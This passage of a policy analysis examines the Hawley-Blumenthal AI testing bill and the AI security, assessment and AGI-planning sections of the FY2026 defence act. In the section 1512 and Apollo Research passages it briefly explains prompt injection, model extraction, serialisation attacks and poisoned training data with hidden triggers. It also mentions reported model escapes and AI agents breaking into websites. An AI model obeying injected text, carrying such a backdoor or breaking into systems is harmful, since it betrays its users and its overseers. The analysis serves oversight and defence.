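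The sponsors have promised the public more information than the bill would guarantee. Blumenthal said the bill would involve "providing the public with the information necessary to benefit from AI", according to Sen. Hawley's office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Under the bill, test reports would go to the developers and the oversight plan to Congress, with no requirement to publish a version of either. Supporters can fairly point out that the current voluntary arrangement is also secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the White House's framework for reviewing models, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Requiring a public summary that leaves out the test questions would address most of the concern about the bill's lack of public information.

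The programme could also create a security risk. If the department collected the weights of every frontier model, foreign spies could try to steal them all from one place. The department has long experience of guarding nuclear secrets, and its testers could work inside developers' facilities instead of taking copies. But the bill contains no rules for protecting what developers hand over, whereas Romney's bill ordered the office to write some.

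Compulsory testing might favour large companies too, because lawyers and security staff cost a small firm a bigger share of its budget. Romney's bill included a formal statement that new requirements should not keep out new entrants. The worry seems overdone for companies that train their own models, because any firm that can spend $140 million on a training run can afford to deal with a testing office. It is more serious for companies that adapt other people's models, because the 2025 bill also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system. A ten-person start-up that retrained a very large downloadable model for hospitals could face the same duties and minimum fine as the original developer. An exemption for small firms would solve that, but it would also exempt small firms that strip out a model's safeguards.

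Other critics think the test would not be enough by itself, or would come too late. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted by Biometric Update, says that testing before release is "important, but it is not enough", and wants developers to report harmful events afterwards as well. The bill has no such reporting system. MIRI's analyst likes the bill but wants the government to learn about models before training starts and before companies use them internally. The bill is a little stronger on training than this suggests, because the Secretary could request material from a developer that had begun a training run. But developers would not have to announce a run, so the Secretary would first have to learn of it some other way.

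The criticism is right about internal use. The Act bans only deployment outside the developer's custody, so Larkspur could use an untested model for its own research for a year. The escapes and break-ins that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed suggest that a model can do damage before anyone sells it.

### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Both bills use the same threshold of 10^26 operations. A number like this is available in advance, and an inspector can easily check it against records of chip use. More computing power has also tended to produce more capable models. But Congress cares about what a model can do, and the same amount of computing can produce models with very different abilities.

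One reason is that training methods improve. Suppose developers learn each year to reach the same ability with half the computing power. Two years after Larkspur trained its model with 10^26 operations, a rival could match it with 2.5 × 10^25. The rival's model would be just as dangerous, but nobody would have to test it. Another reason is that a fairly small model trained on biological data might help someone make a pathogen while staying far below the threshold. Romney's bill included models designed for biology or chemistry only if they also exceeded 10^26 operations, so it would not have covered the small ones.

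A fixed threshold will also cover more ordinary models over time, because cheaper chips will let more companies train them with more than 10^26 operations. The department will have to test them all. Congress could raise the threshold to exclude these models, but it would then miss more of the small dangerous ones.

Defenders can reply that a rough threshold is acceptable because it only decides which models the government examines, and the tests then measure the danger. The obvious alternative is a threshold based on ability, like the one for hacking in Executive Order 14409, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it meets that threshold. The defenders' reply works well for ordinary models caught by mistake, which take up only some of the testers' time, but not for dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because the government does not go on to test them. A better rule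 would keep the computing threshold and also let the department examine smaller models when it had specific evidence of a dangerous ability.

The 2025 bill would allow the Secretary to propose a new definition, but the definition would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which has to pass both chambers and go to the president. Biometric Update says the power to propose new definitions could keep the threshold up to date, but developers can change their training methods much faster than Congress can enact a resolution.

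### In Congress

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). Its prospects there looked poor because the chair, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, favours a "light" regulatory touch and had just introduced a bill that would let AI companies seek waivers from federal rules for up to ten years. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the bill in *Sen. Hawley introduces AI oversight legislation* as a serious attempt at transparency and accountability. The American Institute of Physics' tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists Blumenthal as the only cosponsor and shows no action after the bill's introduction.

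In September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about the dangers of the companies' products, the sponsors tried to bypass the committee by writing to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. Solender (2026) reported this on 15 September in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," the sponsors wrote, citing recent cases in which groups of AI agents had broken into public websites.

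The leaders were not persuaded. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he did not see a solution that would get a vote. President Trump called the issue a hoax. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican with an AI bill of his own, thought Congress could not pass one before the November elections, and probably not in the weeks after them either (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

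Cruz was meanwhile working on a different bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Sources in Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) called it the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators also wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, in a draft that would override state AI laws. On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework, which included a role for federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The idea of a government test had therefore gained support by the autumn of 2026, although Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had not advanced.

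## The FY2026 defence act: security standards for AI the Pentagon buys

While the Hawley-Blumenthal bill sat in committee, Congress enacted security rules only for AI that the Pentagon buys or uses, in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 (Public Law 119-60). The House Armed Services Committee approved its version by 55 votes to 2, and its Senate counterpart by 26 to 1. The full House was more divided and passed its bill by 231 to 196 on 10 September 2025. The Senate passed its own on 9 October. Committee leaders then negotiated a single text without a conference committee, according to the Congressional Research Service, and released it on 8 December as an amendment to an unrelated Senate bill, S. 1071. Both chambers passed it by wide margins, and President Trump signed it on 18 December, as the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025) records.

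The act has nearly three times as many AI measures as the previous year's, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), and almost all the AI measures in the drafts reached the final text. Section 1512 requires a security policy for the Pentagon's own AI, section 1513 requires standards for its AI contractors, and section 1532 bans DeepSeek's models. The sections on assessing models and planning for more advanced ones set no security rules for companies.

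### A policy for the Pentagon's own AI

Section 1512 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The text, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), lists attacks the policy must address. Several work only on AI. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them as if its user had written them. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. In a model serialisation attack, an attacker hides harmful code in the file that stores a model, and the code runs when someone loads the file.

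Ordinary security tools can miss some of these attacks. An email scanner looks for viruses and suspicious links, but a prompt injection may contain only plain English sentences. The policy therefore has to cover staff training and the testing, auditing and monitoring of AI systems throughout their working lives.

The Secretary also had to review the department's existing practices and report to the two Armed Services Committees by 31 August 2026. The report must cover the risks from AI tools that staff use without permission, including models from foreign countries of concern, and list any further powers or funding the department needs.

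Section 1512 imposes duties on the department, not companies. A Congressional Research Service summary places the rules on counterfeit parts and data poisoning, and the instruction to build on existing frameworks, in section 1512. In the enacted text they are in section 1513, which does affect companies.

### Standards for contractors

Section 1513 requires the Secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards, and then to make AI contractors follow it. The section covers any AI system the Pentagon acquires and the components used to develop and run it, including the model weights, source code, training data, details of the training methods and software for checking whether the system is trustworthy. Counsel Stack's *Defense Information Assurance Program*, a page of the US Code with its notes, contains the full text.

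Section 1513 covers companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host such a system, so a cloud company that only stores the weights would also have duties. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Rules under the section could therefore apply to most of the leading American developers.

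The framework has to deal with:

- insiders, such as an employee who copies the weights for a foreign government
- the supply chain, including counterfeit parts and poisoned training data
- deliberate tampering with a system
- theft or accidental exposure of a system or its data

It must also include training, continuous monitoring and procedures for reporting incidents.

The standards are supposed to be stricter where theft or tampering would do more harm. The Pentagon must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which the most skilled attackers are most likely to want. The strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of a "national security system", the legal term for computer systems used for intelligence, for commanding forces or as part of a weapon.

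That is a demanding standard for a commercial model. An intelligence agency can keep its system on an isolated network, but a company that serves millions of customers needs copies of the weights on many machines that handle traffic from the internet. The word "similar" lets the Pentagon accept other measures, and the Pentagon will probably have to do so if it wants to buy the same models as everyone else.

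The framework under Section 1513 must draw on NIST's 800 series of computer security guidelines and, as far as feasible, extend the Pentagon's existing programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under CMMC, defence contractors that handle certain sensitive government information have to show that they protect it. Depending on the level, the contractor assesses itself or an outsider does. Section 1513 would fill a gap in CMMC, which does little to protect a frontier model's weights because they normally belong to the developer and are not government information.

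To bring the standards into contracts, the Secretary must amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's purchasing rulebook, "or take other similar action". Contracting officers copy standard clauses from the rulebook into requests for bids and the resulting contracts. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) describes how the existing ban on Huawei equipment works this way. Each bidder declares whether it would supply the banned equipment. If a bidder says no, the officer may rely on that answer unless there is an independent reason to question it.

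Such a system depends on honest declarations, and the False Claims Act gives contractors a strong reason to make them. Under that law, the government can recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. In 2025 the Justice Department reached a steady series of settlements with contractors that had accepted cybersecurity terms without doing the work to meet them, according to *AI Supply Chain and Security*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields.

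A class deviation is a memo that changes the purchasing rules immediately, without the usual long rule-making process. "Other similar action" plausibly includes such a memo, in which case the Pentagon could impose AI standards within months of writing them.

### The ban on DeepSeek

The ban in section 1532 covers any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it. It also covers AI from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20 per cent. The Secretary had 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to require the removal of this AI from the Pentagon's systems and devices. From the same date, contractors may not use it to perform Pentagon contracts.

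The statute only required the Secretary to "consider" issuing guidance to exclude AI from companies that are based in "covered nations" (China, Russia, North Korea and Iran), under their influence or on certain US government lists. Contractors have to stop using that AI only if the Secretary issues the guidance. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, describes this correctly, but several other summaries describe a much wider ban. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes the section as prohibiting AI from covered nations, and the Congressional Research Service and Freshfields read it in a similar way.

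A contractor may still be able to use a Chinese model other than DeepSeek's, such as Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, so the Secretary could exclude its AI after finding that it poses a national security risk. Until then, section 1532 does not stop a contractor from running a downloaded Qwen model on a Pentagon project, although other rules or the contract might.

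Banning AI by developer makes the rule easy to check, and CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than American ones supports this particular ban. But any company can download DeepSeek's weights, retrain them and sell the result under another name. The act also bans "successor" AI, and Freshfields expects difficult questions about what that word covers. An American start-up's product built on DeepSeek's weights seems to be the kind Congress was worried about, but it is unclear from the text whether DeepSeek still counts as its developer.

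The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, for testing or analysis that national security requires, for operations such as counterterrorism and counterintelligence, and for "mission critical functions". Without the testing waiver, the Pentagon could not study the models that its adversaries may be using. The "mission critical functions" ground is much looser, because the act does not define the term. For any waiver, the Secretary must take whatever steps he or she considers necessary to reduce the risk.

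### How a contract term reaches the public's models

In *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects section 1513 to have effects well beyond defence. It argues that the Pentagon buys so much that its terms may help to establish "de facto industry standards", which most companies follow although no law requires them to.

The way companies build and sell AI makes this more likely. Suppose a company offers a model with the same weights to the public through an app and to the Pentagon through a secure cloud. A thief could take the weights from a less secure server that runs the app, so the company has to protect every copy to protect the system it sold to the Pentagon.

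The same applies to poisoned data, because the poisoning happens during training, perhaps before the company knows whether the Pentagon will buy the model. If the company wants to be able to sell the model to the Pentagon, it has to check the data, and its other customers benefit too.

Under CMMC, by contrast, a contractor can often keep the government's files on one protected part of its network and leave the rest of its business unchanged. Securing only a separate government version of an AI model would usually be less effective, because the company would make that version by further training an existing model, and a thief who stole the original would have most of what the Pentagon was trying to protect. The original weights also seem to be among the "associated components" that section 1513 covers, though the Pentagon could interpret the phrase more narrowly when it writes the rules.

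This indirect influence has limits even for a company that sells to the Pentagon. The section covers only systems the Pentagon acquires, so a company could sell the department last year's model and keep a much more capable one for internal research. The newer model's weights would fall outside the rules, even though a foreign government would probably want them more. Rules against theft also make little difference to a model whose weights the developer has already published.

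There may be another gap when the Pentagon buys a model through an intermediary, because the definition covers companies that themselves have an agreement with the Pentagon. If a software firm builds a product on another company's model and sells it to the army, the firm has an agreement but the model's developer may not. The Pentagon could require contractors to pass the terms on to their suppliers. Freshfields expects the rules to reach deep into the supply chain this way, but section 1513 does not mention subcontractors.

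A developer can also refuse the terms and give up the sale. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out publicly over contract terms in February 2026, as Basumallik and colleagues note, so even a major supplier may not agree. Security terms seem less likely to cause such a break, because developers already want to keep rivals from stealing their weights, but the cost of the strictest tier could still deter some.

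Section 1513 protects models from theft and sabotage but does not address a large part of AI safety. A company could meet every standard under the section and still sell the public a model that helps amateurs break into hospitals' computers.

Administrations also use contract terms for purposes unrelated to security. In October 2026 the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent buyers guidance supporting Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause on data rights, disclosure, performance and security for all its AI contracts (Subject to Inquiry, *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements*, 2026). An administration can write or withdraw such terms largely on its own.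 Section 1513 is more durable because Congress has fixed its purpose and only Congress can repeal it.

### Whether the standards are worth their cost

In *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues for section 1513 partly on the grounds that testing may not catch some attacks. An insider or an outside attacker could poison a model's training data so that a particular trigger makes it act against its commanders' intentions. Testers might try thousands of prompts before deployment without hitting the trigger. In that case, protecting the data is a better defence than testing the finished model. Apollo has an interest in the subject, and its memo links the act's provisions to its own research, but this does not weaken the argument.

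Some Pentagon leaders accept the general aim. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, argued that AI companies have a responsibility to protect their models against exploitation (Stassis, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, 2026). Kraus thinks Congress and the Pentagon appear to agree on cybersecurity, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth includes secure use in his definition of responsible AI.

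It is harder to say how much delay the Pentagon will accept for security. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 contains the line "speed wins" and, as Kraus notes, sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with anything that slows AI adoption. A security review that delays a new model by two months could easily look like such a barrier.

Section 1513 gives the Pentagon grounds for a light approach. It requires the Secretary, when writing the contract rules, to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment. Basumallik and colleagues think that Hegseth's memo shows which of these the Pentagon is likely to favour, and that Congress may have to press hard for a rigorous analysis. They seem right, because although the Secretary has to require something of contractors, the act sets no minimum for most of them, and it would be difficult to show that a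 weak rule broke the law.

Freshfields suggests that contractors' greatest practical problem may already be the patchwork of cybersecurity standards and certifications, with the risk of a False Claims Act case if they get one wrong. Besides ordering new standards, the defence act gave the Pentagon until June 2026 to make sure it could identify and eliminate duplicative and inconsistent cybersecurity requirements, according to MeriTalk.

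AI companies may also face new requirements from civilian agencies. A proposed government-wide rule would extend standard data-protection requirements to companies that handle sensitive information for those agencies, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). An AI company that sells to both civilian agencies and the Pentagon could have to satisfy that rule, the civilian AI clause and the Pentagon's AI standards. If all three used the same NIST guidelines, much of the work done for one would count towards the others. Separate paperwork for each would burden small firms most, and Freshfields does not expect the Pentagon's rules to exempt them because of their size.

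To limit the burden, Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to fit the rules to what each company does, so a firm that only stores a model should not have to document how someone else trained it. Where feasible, any extra requirements in the strictest tier should work for all Pentagon software, with special parts for highly capable AI. Freshfields also points out that companies which invested early in meeting the Pentagon's existing security rules gained a competitive edge, but a start-up that cannot afford the investment would not benefit.

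The plan to build on CMMC became more complicated on 13 July 2026, when the Pentagon's chief information officer suspended the programme's second phase. That phase was due to begin in November and would have made certification by outside assessors much more common. In a class deviation, the department then told contracting officers to remove those requirements from existing contracts as well as new ones. The law firm McDermott stresses that the suspension did not repeal the programme's rules, and that contractors must still assess themselves and report the results. By September officials were reviewing contractors' suggestions for reform, according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026).

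The suspension is a welcome saving for most contractors, but for frontier models it removes what may be the most useful part of the programme. A company can wrongly believe that its weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service, and an outside assessor is more likely to find the weakness. The Pentagon could still require outside checks for the strictest AI tier alone, which would cover few companies.

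CMMC's history also suggests that contractors could wait years for AI rules. Congress called for a comprehensive cybersecurity framework for the defence industry in the FY2020 act, signed in December 2019. The Department of Defense published the rule that put CMMC into contracts, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), in September 2025, almost six years later. With the same delay, the first AI security clauses would appear in autumn 2031.

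### The deadlines so far

| Deadline | Section | What the Pentagon had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2026 | 1532 | Require the removal of AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer, and consider excluding AI from other covered companies |
| 16 June 2026 | 1512 | Put a department-wide AI security policy into effect |
| 16 June 2026 | 1513 | Update Congress on its progress with the contractor standards |
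| 31 August 2026 | 1512 | Report to the Armed Services Committees on its existing AI security |
| No date | 1513 | Finish the framework and put it into contracts |

As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the Pentagon met these deadlines. The report and the update go to congressional committees, and the act does not require the Pentagon to publish them or the policy, so the lack of public confirmation is not evidence that it missed the deadlines.

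Some related work is public. Guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September, according to Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026). *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November the Pentagon described AI as a "fundamental requirement" in training its cybersecurity staff. The training corresponds to one element of the policy that section 1512 requires, but neither step is the policy itself.

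The most important weakness in the timetable is that the act sets no deadline for the Pentagon to finish the framework of contractor standards, though the framework must come with a plan that sets its own milestones. The June update was therefore Congress's first formal chance to find out whether the work had started.

On 29 June 2026 the Department of War issued an earlier version of its class deviation, which rewrote the part of the Pentagon's purchasing rules on information security and supply chains. The covering memo lists provisions of the FY2024 and FY2025 defence acts that the rewrite carries out, but does not list section 1513 or section 1532 of the FY2026 act. The ban on using DeepSeek still binds contractors, because the act imposes it on them directly. But unless another clause requires contractors to declare that they comply, the government would find it harder to bring a False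 Claims Act case against a contractor that breaks the ban.

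## The FY2026 defence act: assessing models and planning for more capable ones

Section 1533 of the defence act requires the Pentagon to write a common method for assessing the AI models it uses. Section 1535 sets up a committee to plan for AI far more capable than today's. A separate part of the act, on the intelligence agencies, contains its own testing rules and the remaining parts of a bill to protect frontier models from foreign spies.

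### One method for the whole Pentagon

Section 1533 creates a "cross-functional team", a group with members from many parts of the department. The text, in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), puts the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer in charge. The other members represent the offices that run the department's networks, lead AI work in the services and combatant commands, direct research and buy equipment. Their main job is to write an assessment framework, which must cover:

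- how well a model has to perform, how to test it and when to check it again
- what records of its development the department needs
- compliance with ethical principles on the use of AI
- security, including the government's approval scheme for cloud services, FedRAMP
- how the Pentagon can rely on assessments that other agencies have already done

The section does not name CAISI, but the last item could help it. If CAISI tested a model before release, the Pentagon could count that work towards its own assessment, which would give the developer another reason to volunteer for the test.

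The team must also match the depth of an assessment to the risk of the intended use. A model might get a light check before drafting routine emails and a much deeper one before helping to plan air strikes. The team must design a process for reviewing and approving each use, so a model approved for one use would not automatically be cleared for others.

The Secretary of Defense must then assess every "major" AI system by 1 January 2028. To count as major, a system must be part of, or materially affect, an information system that the government rates as high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm. It must also have at least 500 users in the department each year and support military activities or the department's ordinary business. Systems that the department uses only for research or testing are exempt.

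Basumallik and colleagues think these limits may leave out the systems that matter most, because the Pentagon could give its most powerful AI to only a few people. For example, a unit of 40 specialists might use a model to find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, while thousands of clerks use a chatbot to fill in forms. The Pentagon must assess the chatbot if it is connected to an important enough system, but does not have to assess the specialists' model. The objection is strong, because the number of users is a poor guide to how much damage a system can do. The Pentagon could still apply the framework to smaller systems voluntarily.

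The act also sets no pass mark, so the Pentagon decides what counts as a good result. It does not require the department to withdraw a system that does badly. Basumallik and colleagues accept that numbers written into a statute would soon be outdated, but they would have liked more guidance on vague terms such as "governance structures". Congress could have avoided outdated numbers by requiring the Secretary to explain in writing any decision to keep using a system that had failed.

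The timetable is slow, given that companies release new frontier models many times a year. The team had to exist by 1 June 2026, but its framework is not due until 1 June 2027. A system the Pentagon was already using when the act became law could run for two years before anyone had to assess it. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement processes for "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models. That period ended in early October, eight months before the framework is due. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear how the Pentagon will coordinate the two efforts. Buyers may have settled into new habits by the time the team tells them how to assess what they buy.

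The section is partly meant to make it easier to develop or buy models quickly, so speed and assessment do not have to conflict. A single assessment method could save time if it stopped the army and the navy from testing the same product separately. But Kraus warns that the Pentagon may carry out the section with less attention to safety than its wording suggests. Hegseth's "speed wins" strategy also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

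Section 1534 adds "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can try AI without affecting live systems. A task force had to brief Congress on its goals by 1 August 2026. Basumallik and colleagues praise the attention to beginners, who can make mistakes safely in a sandbox, but they want a clearer route from a successful experiment to everyday use. Section 1533 could provide part of that route, because a system loses its research exemption once the Pentagon deploys it.

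### A committee on artificial general intelligence

Section 1535 creates the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) highlighted the most unusual part of its work, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that can match people across most tasks that require thinking. The act does not define it, but according to Kraus, an earlier version of the bill covered any AI that might equal or surpass people at most mental tasks.

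The act does not define AGI, so the committee does not have to argue about whether a particular model qualifies. A reluctant committee could also use the lack of a definition to treat AGI as distant. The wording limits that risk by requiring a policy for any system "more advanced than any existing" one, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

The Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which also includes the second-ranking officer of each military service. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the committee must forecast how AI might develop towards AGI, looking at frontier models, AI agents, new kinds of chip and the infrastructure that future systems would need. It must also study what the country's adversaries are doing, including any attempt to build AGI, and develop ways to defend against it.

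The committee must also consider how advanced AI would affect officers in charge of operations, and how people could override it. Its strategy must include ethical, policy and technical limits that preserve "appropriate human decision making", though only "to the extent practical". For instance, an AI that intercepts incoming missiles may have to act before an officer can review each shot. The committee would then have to decide which choices an officer should make in advance, such as when to switch the system on and what it may fire at.

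Both chambers had proposed such a committee. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which says it helped shape both versions, the final text draws on section 235 of the House bill and section 1626 of the Senate bill. Congress Docket, a bill tracker, also lists a stand-alone Senate bill, S. 2604, for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with the same starting date and two leaders as the final act. Including a version in each defence bill made the committee more likely to survive, since negotiators had to settle the wording but neither chamber had to persuade the other to accept the idea. Section 1533 may have been harder to keep, because Americans for Responsible Innovation says it helped ensure that the section survived the negotiations.

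The committee's members have the authority to change budgets and plans, but they are very busy. Basumallik and colleagues expect some to be tempted to send subordinates, who might draft a report that satisfies Congress and postpone the harder disagreements. If the committee started on time and met only as often as the act requires, it would meet three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. It then continues until the end of 2027 with nothing further to deliver. Basumallik and colleagues think those last 11 months could matter more than the report, because the committee could use them to put its policies into practice.

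The act requires the deputy secretary to publish the unclassified part of the report, so outsiders will be able to judge whether the committee did serious thinking. They cannot do this with the briefings on section 1533.

### How the AI security playbook got into the act

The steering committee and the assessment team came through the Armed Services Committees, but the AI security playbook began with the U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the bill on 11 June 2025 with one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. It directed the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending the most capable AI from theft, and covered AI whose theft would gravely threaten national security, such as systems that match human experts in biological weapons, hacking or self-improvement.

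The playbook would have identified weak points in data centres and at AI developers, and the items that would help a thief most if stolen, including model weights and insights about how to train a model. Limits on access to the weights would not stop an engineer from memorising a better training method and giving it to a rival.

Under the bill, the NSA would also have considered whether some AI might need so much security that the government would have to be closely involved in developing or overseeing it. The NSA would have described a hypothetical project to build such AI in a highly secure government environment, including how to vet staff, control access and respond to emergencies. A clause stated that this part of the playbook would not authorise any regulation. The NSA would still have been planning for a very large change in who builds AI, which seems sensible to do before a crisis.

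LaHood's bill did not advance as a separate bill. AIP's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) records its introduction and no later action. But the House had referred it to the Intelligence Committee, where LaHood and two of his cosponsors were members. Chemical Facility Security News thought this might give them enough influence to get the bill considered, and noted that it authorised no new funding.

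The House Intelligence Committee writes its own annual bill, the Intelligence Authorization Act, which sets policy for the spy agencies. It marked up the bill on 10 September 2025, partly in closed session, according to the transcript in its *Intelligence Authorization Markup* (2025). The playbook is section 411 of the committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which it reported on 28 November. The committee kept most of LaHood's text but gave the NSA more time to report and told it to consult other agencies, including CAISI, where appropriate.

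Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, sponsored a Senate version, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*. The text in ETO AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) calls for "guidance" and does not mention a playbook. The Senate version added sabotage and the AI supply chain to the threats and left out the hypothetical government project.

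The two intelligence committees then negotiated a joint text, and the intelligence act became Division F of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). GovWin marked section 6601 as new because it compared the final defence act with the drafts of the defence bill, and the section had come from the intelligence bill.

| Version | What the NSA would write | Whom it would guard against | Study of a government-run AI project | Reports to Congress |
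|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaHood's bill, June 2025 | Playbook | States and other well-resourced thieves | Yes | After 90 and 270 days |
| House intelligence bill, November 2025 | Playbook | States and other well-resourced thieves | Yes | After 180 days and one year |
| Young and Kelly's bill, November 2025 | Guidance | Foreign states and other well-resourced foreign thieves | No | After 180 days and one year |
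| Section 6601, December 2025 | Guidance | Hostile states | No | None |

The final wording is closest to the Senate bill. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) adds the guidance to the duties of the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which Congress had written into law a year earlier. The NSA must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, the parts of its supply chain that would most help a hostile state, and ways to detect attacks and recover from them.

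The section also lost most of the provisions that would have let anyone check the NSA's work. It sets no deadline, and the NSA does not have to send Congress a report or release a public version. The earlier bills required the NSA to interview experts and visit the places where companies develop AI. Under the final act, the NSA "may" work with companies that volunteer and may give them computing power. It must issue the guidance, but it can do so in classified form and choose who receives it.

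Some flexibility makes sense, because detailed advice on how foreign spies steal model weights would also help other thieves. The missing deadline is harder to defend, because secrecy did not require Congress to drop it. Both House versions would have allowed a classified annex and still required the NSA to finish within a year. The two committees did not explain the change in their published statement on the division.

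### Testing in the intelligence agencies

Under section 6602, the head of each intelligence agency must "track and evaluate" the AI that the agency buys or builds. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) lists the qualities to judge, including efficacy, safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness, but sets no method for judging them. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, the two intelligence committees say that agencies should, at a minimum, record where training data came from if the information is readily available, keep testing systems in real-world conditions, monitor products after buying them, and set conditions for retraining a system or taking it out of use.

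Setting those conditions may be the most useful of these steps. If an agency decides in advance how many errors are too many, its staff will find it harder to excuse a failing system that they have come to rely on. But these steps are the committees' opinion, and section 6602 does not require them. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes documentation of data and ongoing testing as part of the section, which overstates the duty.

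Under Section 6603, the intelligence agencies' Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer must set testing standards "in proportion to risk" (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*). The standards must cover common uses such as translating text and recognising objects in images. A translation model that drops the word "not" does little harm in a digest of foreign newspapers, but the same mistake in an intercepted message about a planned attack could get people killed, so testers should demand a much lower error rate there. These standards test whether a model does its job, and the section does not mention tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

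The section also applies the agencies' AI policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models the agencies run on classified systems. Agencies can download these models for free and might otherwise treat them more casually than products they had paid for. The Senate Intelligence Committee said in its *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) that its original version would put these models under the same oversight as commercial ones.

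That Senate bill also had a separate section with requirements for "high-impact" AI, a category that does not appear in section 6602 or 6603. It would have required the NSA's AI centre to set up a research testbed with frontier AI companies. The closest provision in the final act lets the NSA lend computing power to volunteers.

### Who has to do what

All five sections place duties on officials, and none of them orders a company to do anything.

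| Section | What officials must do | What the act leaves open | Effect outside government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Write a framework and assess major systems by 1 January 2028 | The pass mark, and what happens after a bad result | Suppliers may have to provide records and test results |
| 1535 | Plan for advanced AI and publish a report by 31 January 2027 | Whether anyone acts on the plan | None directly |
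| 6601 | Write and publish security guidance | When, and who may read it | Developers may follow it |
| 6602 | Track and evaluate AI in each agency | How, and what happens after a bad result | Suppliers may meet new contract terms |
| 6603 | Set standards for testing models | When, and whether agencies must test before buying | Suppliers may face tests before a sale |

The steering committee's section comes closest to requiring only planning. Section 1533 requires a plan and then assessments, so it is the strongest of the five on evaluation. Section 6602 already binds agency heads, although one who did very little could probably claim to comply.

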